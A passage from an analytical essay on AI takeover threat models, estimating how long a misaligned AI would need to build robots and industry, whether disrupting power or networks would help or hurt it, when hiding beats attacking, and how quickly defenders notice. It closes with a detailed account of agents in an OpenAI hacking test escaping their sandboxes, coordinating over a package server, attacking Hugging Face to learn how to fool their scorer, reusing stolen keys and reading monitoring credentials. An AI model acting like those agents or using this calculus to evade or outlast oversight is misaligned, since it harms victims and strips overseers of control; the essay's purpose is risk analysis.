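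The hidden agents would also have to account for the chips they use, because compute is scarce and researchers waiting for chips have a reason to ask who is using them. A hundred agents could perhaps pass for a forgotten experiment, but the deployment has to grow to take over the company, and ten thousand would be harder to explain. Cotra grants that slower AI progress would give people more chances to notice, but she doesn't think it's obvious that they would.

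## Estimating how long an AI needs to build robots and industry

An AI with thousands of chips, whether rented, stolen or taken over inside its developer, still depends on people to generate its electricity and replace broken parts. To end that dependence, it would have to replace those people with machines. Forecasts of when AI could do this range from less than ten years to never, so this is the slowest of the AI's tasks and the one whose timing is hardest to predict.

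### What physical independence would take

In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to keep growing their own population without any human labour, physical or mental. In her example, if a plague killed everyone, these systems would keep the power plants running and repair whatever broke. They would also expand by mining quartz, turning it into silicon and etching the silicon into chips.

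These jobs become urgent at different times. Electricity has to flow without a break, and repairs can wait for days or weeks at most. Chips and solar panels last for years, so an AI that inherited the world's existing machines could put off opening a chip factory for a long time. It would eventually need mines and chip factories, because otherwise its stock of working machines would keep shrinking.

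People still do most of this work. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in the world's factories. South Korea has the highest density, at 1,066, or about one robot for every nine employees. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees.

Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for an AI that wanted to drive humanity extinct and carry on afterwards. An AI does not need to be self-sufficient to escape, entrench itself or rule living people.

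### The disagreement between Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

Lee and Cotra disagree partly about whether today's humanoid robots are limited by their hardware or their intelligence. Lee points out that the human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and he finds no robot hand that comes close. Cotra suspects that the robots mainly lack intelligence, as self-driving cars did. If so, better AI would make existing robot bodies useful quite suddenly.

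Remotely controlled robots can help test this, because a person supplies the intelligence and only the robot's body limits what it can do. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with hooks that have no sense of touch. Humanoid robots may be similar, since the IFR finds that most of their current uses are specialised and often still need a human operator (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). This evidence favours Cotra's view on hands, at least for work that people can rearrange to suit a clumsy machine. Lee himself allows that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

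Durability is a better argument for Lee's view. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Nobody will buy a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week. Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company that makes wheeled delivery robots that travel at four miles an hour. When he visited six years earlier, the robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins are the reasons.

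Lee also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion of them. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate that trend if production of good robots were doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but he doesn't think anyone can predict when the machines will become reliable enough.

Their last dispute concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have and textbooks leave out. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and manuals remain. The rest of humanity might then need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, since chip factories cannot keep up with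 demand, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn the rest by reading, experimenting and failing for a while. The moderator, Clara Collier, points out that the argument about incentives works less well for obscure suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those.

Lee argues from the record of machines that human engineers developed for ordinary profits. Cotra's forecast assumes much more intelligent AI, and if she is right about that, the record may be a poor guide. But intelligence does not shorten every delay. Testing whether a motor lasts a year still takes a year, even if engineers test many at once. So even readers who share Cotra's expectations about the speed of AI progress have a reason to give some weight to later dates than hers.

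### Weaker forms of independence

Cotra thinks milestones short of full self-sufficiency may matter more for policy. One is an AI that supplies all the expertise while people wearing head cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, if the people were willing. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands of human helpers could be enough for millions of robots. Lee thinks tens of millions of people might be necessary, because the work is spread across many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 percent of the job that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile.

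A takeover is harder for an AI that depends on tens of millions of people, because it cannot control them all secretly and would be harmed if they stopped working. If it depends on only a few hundred, Cotra notes, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

An even smaller milestone would be a single site with one power plant, one data centre and one robot workshop. With solar panels and batteries, it would need no fuel deliveries. Its robots could repair one another and replace failed chips, but they could not make new ones. If the data centre had 10,000 chips, 5 percent failed each year and the site started with 2,000 spares, the spares would last four years. Such a site could keep an AI running after it lost contact with suppliers, but could not protect it from soldiers. Nor could the site grow into an industrial economy unless the AI also learned to make the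 parts it needed.

### Robot output in 2026

Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would suggest he was wrong. Makers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Counterpoint expected over 50,000 for all of 2026, about triple the 16,000 installations reported in its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

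Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one firm's figure of 19,100 for the first half of the year and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an even higher count from another Chinese industry body. The IFR found only about 7,000 sales in 2025, but it left out consumer and military robots and those under 140 centimetres tall.

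Most of these robots do little that would help an AI build anything. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that more than 85 percent of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent in Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026. Susanne Bieller of the IFR said in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) that carmakers were testing single- or double-digit numbers of humanoids per plant. The rise in output is therefore evidence against Lee on quantity, but it hardly bears on his doubts about usefulness and repair costs.

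Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous, but their number is growing more slowly. Factories had 5 million in use in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The total had more than doubled in seven years. Most are arms fixed in one place, and people bring them parts and repair them.

### From 20,000 robots to 10 million

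The time to build a large robot workforce depends on how many times the workforce must double and how long each doubling takes. The number of doublings is log₂(target ÷ start). Going from 20,000 robots to 10 million means multiplying by 500, which takes about nine doublings (2⁹ = 512). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that one company, AgiBot, had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. Ten million is twice the current number of industrial robots but may be far too few for self-sufficiency, so the table also includes the 100 million and the billion that Lee mentioned.

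| Time per doubling | To 10 million | To 100 million | To 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 63 years | 86 years | 109 years |
| 2 years | 18 years | 25 years | 31 years |
| 1 year | 9 years | 12 years | 16 years |
| 1 month | 9 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 1 week | 9 weeks | 12 weeks | 16 weeks |

The starting number of robots has little effect on the estimate, since using the count of 40,000 instead of 20,000 removes only one doubling. The doubling time and wear matter much more. If factories build as many robots in a year as existed at its start, but a third of the existing ones fail, the total grows by two thirds instead of doubling. Growing from 20,000 to 10 million robots then takes about 12 years instead of nine.

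**One doubling every seven years** requires nothing new, since industrial robots already grow at roughly that rate.

**One doubling a year** is slower than humanoid makers managed in 2026, so for the first few years it only requires customers to keep buying. Bank of America's forecast, reported by Reuters, is close to this rate, with shipments rising from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, or one doubling about every 13 months. Later doublings are harder. The ninth adds about 5 million robots in a year, about eight times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025.

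Customers would buy that many robots only if each one saved more than it cost. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour. A robot that broke beyond repair after one week would have saved only about $5,000. So yearly doubling up to 10 million assumes that engineers have largely succeeded in making the robots durable.

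If robots and their factories doubled every month, they would have to build a second copy of everything that already existed in that time, including the mines and power plants that supply them. No industry of this kind has come close to that rate. To reach it, an AI would need either production methods that nobody has yet developed or a large stock of existing factories to take over.

### Estimates of how fast a robot economy could grow

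Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow once machines had replaced all human labour. He uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An economy without human workers could make all its inputs, including the robots, and reinvest all its output. Binder applies a method developed by John von Neumann and finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If the economy gave half its output to people, output would double every 20 months.

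He also models the transition from today's economy, in which robots and the machine tools to make them are scarce. Total output would take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in two more. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, because robots start as a tiny part of the economy and can draw on everything that people have already built. If the number rose from 50,000 to 20 million in four years, for example, it would double every five or six months. Reaching 10 million robots could therefore credibly take less than nine years, even without exotic technology.

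The calculation assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work and that such an AI could operate robots well, so it doesn't settle when the growth could begin, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about. It also relies on averages for whole industries, which cannot capture tacit knowledge. Binder partly answers concerns about hardware, finding that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth.

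Binder argues that a few tasks that only people can do would not hold growth back much. If people had to do one task in twenty, moving workers from the other nineteen tasks to that one could let production grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But relying on people for even that one task would be a serious weakness for a misaligned AI, because its fast-growing robot economy could stop if they refused to work.

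*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, discusses a case for faster growth, with weekly doublings, and the limits that natural resources would set. It describes three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that reproduce themselves, and finally builds things atom by atom. *The Industrial Explosion*, an earlier Forethought essay, used biology to suggest that doubling times could fall to days or weeks but probably no further. A reader objected that evolution did not select for the fastest possible growth, so a superintelligence might achieve faster growth than organisms do.

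Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, used the same comparison in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. Grass doubles every few weeks on sunlight and a little water, and algae double in hours, so he sees no physical law against a robot economy growing that fast. He called this an upper bound that people would reach only after a long series of improvements. Grass is good evidence that such fast doubling is possible in principle, but because it contains no motors or chips and needs no mines, it is almost no evidence of how soon an industry of steel and silicon could achieve it.

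### Shortcuts

An AI might not have to build its industry from nothing. Kokotajlo suggests that a wealthy company with superintelligent AI could buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots, much as governments converted factories in wartime. Cars and robots use similar materials and components. If plants that build 10 million cars a year made one robot in place of each car, they would make 10 million robots in the first year after conversion, without needing nine doublings.

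Converting existing factories is the best reason to take fast estimates seriously, but it is limited to the capacity that already exists. Further growth needs new factories and more electricity, and Binder expects power to be slow to expand. Conversion also requires the cooperation of owners, suppliers and staff. An AI might win their cooperation with money and a false account of its purpose, but it couldn't hide the fact that the car industry had stopped making cars.

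Human helpers could speed things up further. Kokotajlo imagines superintelligent AI directing millions of paid workers, many of them unskilled, in special economic zones. The AI would watch them through their phones and tell them where each part goes. He regards this as a stage before robots take over the work. An AI could start it sooner than any plan that needs capable robots, and most of the workers might never learn whose aims they were serving. Until robots replaced them, however, people could stop the project by staying home or arresting the managers.

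Biological or nanoscale machines are the only shortcut that might avoid both the delay and the publicity. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. At one doubling a day, a gram of these machines would grow to a tonne in 20 days (2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000). Lee thinks enough clever AIs would probably find a way eventually, but that it might require a different kind of technology and decades of development.

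Nobody can reliably estimate how long this route would take, because the amount of experimentation it would need is unknown. Living cells show that small self-copying machines can exist, but not that anyone could design ones that generate power, make chips or fight. Cotra thinks it is hard to argue that the probability is very low, which seems fair for an AI far more intelligent than any human expert. Anyone who relies on this route should say so openly, since most of their scenario would then depend on it, and should include in their estimate the months or years of research before the fast growth starts.

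### Whether a disruption could cover the build

No cyber disruption on record lasted long enough to hide the construction of an industry. A cyberattack stopped carmaking at Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. Even if an AI could double its industrial capacity every month, which nobody knows how to do, it would complete only one doubling in that time. A longer and wider disruption would also cut off the parts and electricity the AI needed to build.

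Building quietly over several years would be hard too. An AI that ordered 10,000 humanoids through a front company would be buying a fifth of the output that Counterpoint expected for 2026, in a market where AgiBot and Unitree sell about three-quarters of the robots. It might get enough machines for a workshop without attracting notice, but it could not get mines, power stations and chip factories that way.

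A large robot industry would therefore almost certainly have to grow openly and with human consent, unless biological or nanoscale machines made it unnecessary. People may well consent. Binder expects enormous profits and fierce rivalry between countries, so if one country banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring country. The AI could behave well throughout, as in Christiano's scenario, and let people build everything it would later need.

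In that case the years of building come before the window opens, and the window only has to be long enough for the AI to take control of existing robots. That might take hours if they all receive their software from a few companies. When a scenario happens then matters more than how long its blackout lasts. In 2026, an AI that seized every humanoid in the world would have tens of thousands of machines, most of them bought to perform, guide visitors or collect data. It would still need people to keep its power on. If Cotra is right, an AI might no longer need people for that by the late 2030s.

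## Counting what the disruption costs the AI

Until AI can supply itself, a misaligned AI depends on the same electricity, networks and spare parts as everyone else. An attack that cuts off its opponents' supply may cut off its own. A visible attack also alerts people who previously had no reason to look for the AI. Both effects have to be subtracted from whatever time the disruption gains.

### Power and spare parts

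A data centre that loses grid power switches to diesel generators, which must also power the cooling. Certified sites must store at least 12 hours of fuel, and many store enough for 48 or even 72 hours, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* puts the upper end at 96 hours.

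After that, somebody has to deliver more diesel. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* calculates that a 500-megawatt data centre would burn about 870,000 gallons a day. The company sells a rival kind of generator, which gives it an interest in making diesel look impractical, but the sum is easy to check (73 gallons per megawatt per hour). If a tanker lorry carries 9,000 gallons, the site needs nearly 100 deliveries a day, from depots that may have lost power themselves. A small AI running as three copies on 48 rented chips would use only about 60 gallons a day before cooling, but as a tenant it wouldn't control the fuel tank.

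People also decide who gets electricity when it is scarce. Bloomberg Government's *Diesel Poised to Rise as Grids Look for Data Center Backup Power* (2026) reported that during severe cold in January 2026, the US Department of Energy let the country's largest grid operator order data centres, as a last resort, to switch to their own generators so that households could have the power.

The AI's weights would survive a blackout because disks keep their data without electricity. Engineers who restored the grid for their own reasons would also restore power to the AI's machines. A short blackout would therefore delay the AI, but it could end the AI if nobody repaired the grid.

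Hardware fails even when the power stays on. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports that a training run on 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes. On a run with about 32,000 chips, hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Cables and network cards also fail. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 chips would fail within half an hour.

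These figures make an AI look more fragile than it is. Many of the faults don't destroy a chip, and they stop training only because all the chips have to work at once. A running copy depends only on its own chips. At Meta's rate, a copy on 16 chips would be interrupted about every 78 days.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a better guide to lasting damage, which is IBM's experience that 2 to 5 percent of hardware failed each month and that the vendor had to repair much of it. At those rates, and with no repairs, the isolated site with 10,000 chips and 2,000 spares would run out of spares in four to ten months, compared with four years at a 5 percent annual failure rate.

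### Could an AI survive killing everyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, has compared losing to a powerful AI with a world in which "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts, a research group, replies that both sides can lose a conflict. An AI that killed everyone now would probably doom itself, because nobody would be left to run the power plants or make replacement parts for them. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on a few key companies at each step and on the tacit knowledge of their engineers.

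AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might learn to do all this work, but argues that it couldn't be confident of its ability without practising, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. The AI could instead coerce or persuade the experts it needed. But these are particular people scattered around the world, so getting their help would be harder than recruiting whoever is willing.

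The argument applies only to an AI that cares about the long term, as AI Impacts acknowledges. It also assumes that the AI thinks ahead. One commenter in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI) imagines a system that seizes data centres, communications and power without considering the consequences. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is left to provide it. A failed takeover could therefore still be a catastrophe, because the AI's dependence on people would ruin its plan without having saved them.

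Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the AI would be doomed. He imagines that everyone has died and that one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each set can run another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap and repair one another. Solar panels work for 30 years, and Byrnes thinks well-kept chips could last for decades. The AI would have that time to work out how to make new chips, perhaps by methods too slow and costly for any human company.

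A critic replied that the machines would stop long before then. Without people, the grid would collapse within days, and the AI would lose power within two weeks. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel for this reason. Home solar systems often switch off when the grid fails, but he thinks a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and other common parts. The critic, who had missed that the AI was off the grid, then conceded that such an AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

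A fast grid failure would therefore be a serious problem for an AI that runs in data centres, but hardly a problem for one with its own solar panels. It is unclear whether such a small base could work. Byrnes assumes that one chip can run a human-level AI. But a terabyte model on 16 H100s draws about 11 kilowatts. If a 400-watt panel averages 80 watts over day and night, one copy would need about 140 panels, plus batteries. Others doubt that the robots could keep replacing themselves, because each one built from scrap might be clumsier than the one that built it, until they could no longer build working replacements.

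AI Impacts has the stronger argument about an AI that strikes in 2026 without preparing. Byrnes shows that its conclusion would not hold for an AI that had first set up several such bases with capable robots, which is a much smaller task than building an independent industry. Even then, rebuilding from scrap would be riskier than waiting until the AI no longer needed people. Anyone proposing a scenario that relies on scavenging should therefore explain where the robots came from and what powers them in the first week.

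### The cost of raising the alarm

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025 to test how American officials might react to an open attack by AI agents. The players, including current and former officials, advised the president after a fictional cyberattack of unknown origin killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

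Because the players didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. An AI could lose its machines this way before anyone suspected it.

The uncertainty could also help the AI. In the exercises, some players suspected China and wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, while others suspected an AI and wanted China's help to lock down networks. They saw the two responses as incompatible. An AI might gain days while governments accused each other, though a war between them could destroy the power supply and networks it ran on. The exercises are limited evidence, since each lasted two hours and the organisers decided when to reveal the truth. Still, they are a reason not to assume that confused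 officials would leave data centres alone.

An open attack by an AI can justify measures that nobody would take on suspicion alone. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers shutting down the internet worldwide and using nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics. He doubts that either would work reliably and considers them only for an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. A hidden copy that harms nobody is far from being such a threat, but it might become one by blacking out a continent. Even then, an electromagnetic attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to respond.

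### When hiding pays and when attacking pays

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when someone with a secret way into a computer system should use it. They describe the access by two probabilities. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner leaves it alone, and stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work if the owner uses it. What the owner stands to gain varies from year to year, so the owner picks a threshold and acts only when the stakes reach it. The access is then worth

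*V* = *qG* ÷ [(1 − *wP*) + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

where *q* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *G* is the average gain when they do, and *w* is the value today of a gain next year (they use 0.9).

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die decides each year's stakes and persistence is 0.8. If stealth is also 0.8, using the access makes losing it no more likely, so the best policy is to use it every year, and the access is worth 12.5. If stealth is only 0.1, the owner should wait for a roll of three or more, and the access is worth 4.3. When persistence is as low as 0.1, waiting is pointless because the access will probably vanish anyway. They conclude that waiting is better when stealth is low, persistence is high and the largest gains come rarely.

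A misaligned AI's access to its developer's network fits this description, except that the AI may lose the machines it runs on as well as the access. Copying itself quietly has high stealth, so under the formula the AI should do it at the first good opportunity. Causing a blackout has very low stealth, so it is worth doing only for a large gain or when the access is about to disappear.

The formula assumes that the range of possible stakes stays the same, so it leaves out one reason to wait. If people are putting AI in charge of more factories and weapons each year, an AI that keeps quiet can expect a better chance later. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a reason to hurry instead, since people who have built one superintelligence could build another that might become a rival.

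Staying hidden therefore suits an AI that still needs human-run supplies, expects to keep its access and becomes more capable of acting over time. That describes most AIs trying to escape or entrench themselves. Open disruption makes more sense if the AI expects its developer to shut it down or replace it soon, since an AI with no other copy then has little to lose. It can also make sense if the AI's remaining tasks are short and its own power and networks lie outside the damage. An AI that already controls enough robots and power stations to do without human help would risk the least by causing disruption.

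Past attacks show how much stealth varies. Axelrod and Iliev describe an attack, which they attribute to Iran, that reached 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Stuxnet went undetected for 17 months, but its code eventually escaped from the plant, which alerted operators of critical infrastructure in other countries.

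### Disabling only the responders

An AI might try to keep its electricity and avoid public notice by disrupting only the people who could stop it. It would leave the power grid alone and disable the security team's alerts, messaging and remote access.

This is harder than causing broad damage because the attacker has to be right about much more. Someone can cut power to a city without knowing who lives there, but an AI that wants to blind its developer's security staff has to know who they are, which tools and backup channels they use, and who else could order a shutdown. It also has to keep its own connections running through the same company's network. The trade-off that Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty describe between speed, intensity and control is at its worst here, since the AI needs all three at once.

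Even a perfectly aimed attack would alert security staff, because they notice when their tools stop working. On 18 November 2025, an oversized file crashed much of the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) says its staff at first wrongly suspected a huge attack. Computer Weekly reported that one reason was that the company's status page, which ran on separate systems, went down at the same time by coincidence. Cloudflare fends off attacks every day, so its staff may be quicker than most people to suspect one, but an AI developer's security staff are probably just as quick.

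Feeding the staff false information, as Stuxnet did, would not raise such an alarm, but the AI would need to know in detail what they expect to see.

### Scenarios in which the attack defeats itself

An analyst can check a scenario for this problem by listing what the AI needs at each stage of its plan, crossing out everything the attack would disable, and working out how long the AI could continue on what is left.

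Suppose an AI blacks out a country for 30 days so that its copies, which run on rented servers there, can earn money and recruit helpers undisturbed. If the servers' owners have 48 hours of generator fuel and can't get more, the copies run for two days and are offline for the other 28. The copies' customers and helpers have no power either, while investigators abroad have all 30 days to work out what happened. A longer blackout would make the plan worse, though someone writing the scenario might present it as a sign of the AI's strength.

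Bringing down the internet to stop governments from coordinating has a similar flaw if the AI's copies are spread over six countries. Governments would still have soldiers, radios and people who can walk into a data centre, while the copies would lose contact with one another, their bank accounts and any robots they control remotely.

A writer can repair the first scenario by moving the servers to a country that keeps its power and having the AI copy itself there before the blackout begins. The plan then survives the blackout, but the blackout helps the AI little because it has already escaped. The attack also gives the developer's staff a reason to check their records of outgoing traffic.

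## Estimating how long defenders take to notice

The first part of an AI's window is the time defenders take to notice what it has done. The best-documented case for estimating this is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice. Counting from other events in the same case gives anything from two days to ten weeks, so an estimate depends heavily on which act the count starts from and who has to notice it.

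### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that had no direct internet access but could fetch software from an internal package server. Agents found weaknesses in that server and used it to exchange messages and get online. The timeline combines OpenAI's technical report with accounts from Hugging Face and METR. All times are UTC.

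| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents on the package server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents get administrator access to the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
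| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashes the server. Staff discover the administrator access, take the server offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again at 00:06 and start a new message board at 16:01 |
| 11 July | Agents get confidential data out of Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 and run their own commands there from 16:07 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off. Their last recorded action is at 14:14 |
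| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI agent system has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | At 12:03, a monitoring tool raises an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials and realise that they are probably investigating the same incident |
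| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in.

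### Where the accounts differ

The sources disagree mainly about when OpenAI knew. Reuters reported, in an article carried by CTech as *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, that staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but Reuters could not establish why they had looked. OpenAI later gave the alert on Sunday 19 July as the reason, and dated the link to Hugging Face to the following day. So OpenAI knew on 19 July that its agents were misbehaving, and on 20 July that they had probably attacked Hugging Face.

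Reuters also wrote that the companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July. Either date is compatible with Reuters' report if its sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's responsibility, since the earlier contact only concerned OpenAI's own data. OpenAI told Reuters that the article contained several inaccuracies but declined to specify them.

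The accounts differ less about the start. Reuters dates the attempted breakout to around 9 July, while OpenAI's logs show agents on the internet a day earlier. METR says the main message board opened on the evening of 8 July, about five hours after agents had set up a less important one. The timing of the earlier board fits OpenAI's time of 16:01.

Hugging Face's records confirm much of what the agents did outside OpenAI. The account of OpenAI's alerts and decisions comes mostly from OpenAI itself, because its agreement with METR did not cover how the company investigated the incident. But OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings that its staff failed to act on, so those admissions are fairly good evidence.

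### What the agents were after

The agents wanted to pass a test, and Hugging Face thought they had come to steal the answers, according to its technical timeline (quoted at length in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). METR read the reasoning of about 1,300 agents and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's evidence on motive is better, because Hugging Face could see only what the agents did.

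OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about that check.

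Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and the attack slowed. The agents were not trying to escape for good, and their models stayed on OpenAI's chips, so the incident is evidence about how long people take to notice hacking by AI agents. Noticing a single copy of a model running quietly on an outside server could take much longer.

### Why detection was slow

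One of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, within 28 hours of the agents gaining administrator access. Staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board, but let the test continue. A real break-in is easy to mistake for part of a hacking test, because agents are supposed to hack in one.

Staff recognised the administrator-level break-in on 5 July, nine days after it happened. Incident-response leaders still did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered, and tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a series of missed warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

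No one was routinely watching the test runs either. An OpenAI employee told Time that the company carefully monitors agents on its coding platform but does not monitor models under evaluation by default (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). People familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce too much data for employees to follow in real time.

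The alert that raised the alarm at OpenAI on 19 July came from activity against its own systems, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Some of the agents active that day had found a stolen key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Without this later activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role in the attack, so the figure of eleven and a half days is partly a matter of luck. Anthropic was lucky too. Booth recounts that it discovered unauthorised access by its Mythos model when a researcher, having lunch in a park, received an email from the model.

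Hugging Face noticed faster, although it also missed early signals. Several of its security tools reacted during the attack, but nobody connected the signals or ranked them as serious in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). About 7,700 of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions happened on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with eventually connecting the signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

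Hugging Face then used AI to analyse the attack logs in hours instead of days. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. The analysis still didn't reveal whose agents had carried out the attack.

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut them down, and it began doing so six days after Hugging Face had cut them off. A scenario may therefore have a long detection time even if the victim notices the attack within hours, because the people who can stop the AI may work elsewhere.

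Delay also gave the agents chances to weaken the defences. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the order to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to silence the tool, but an AI that wanted to stay hidden would have good reason to try.

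### How far the case applies to an AI that hides

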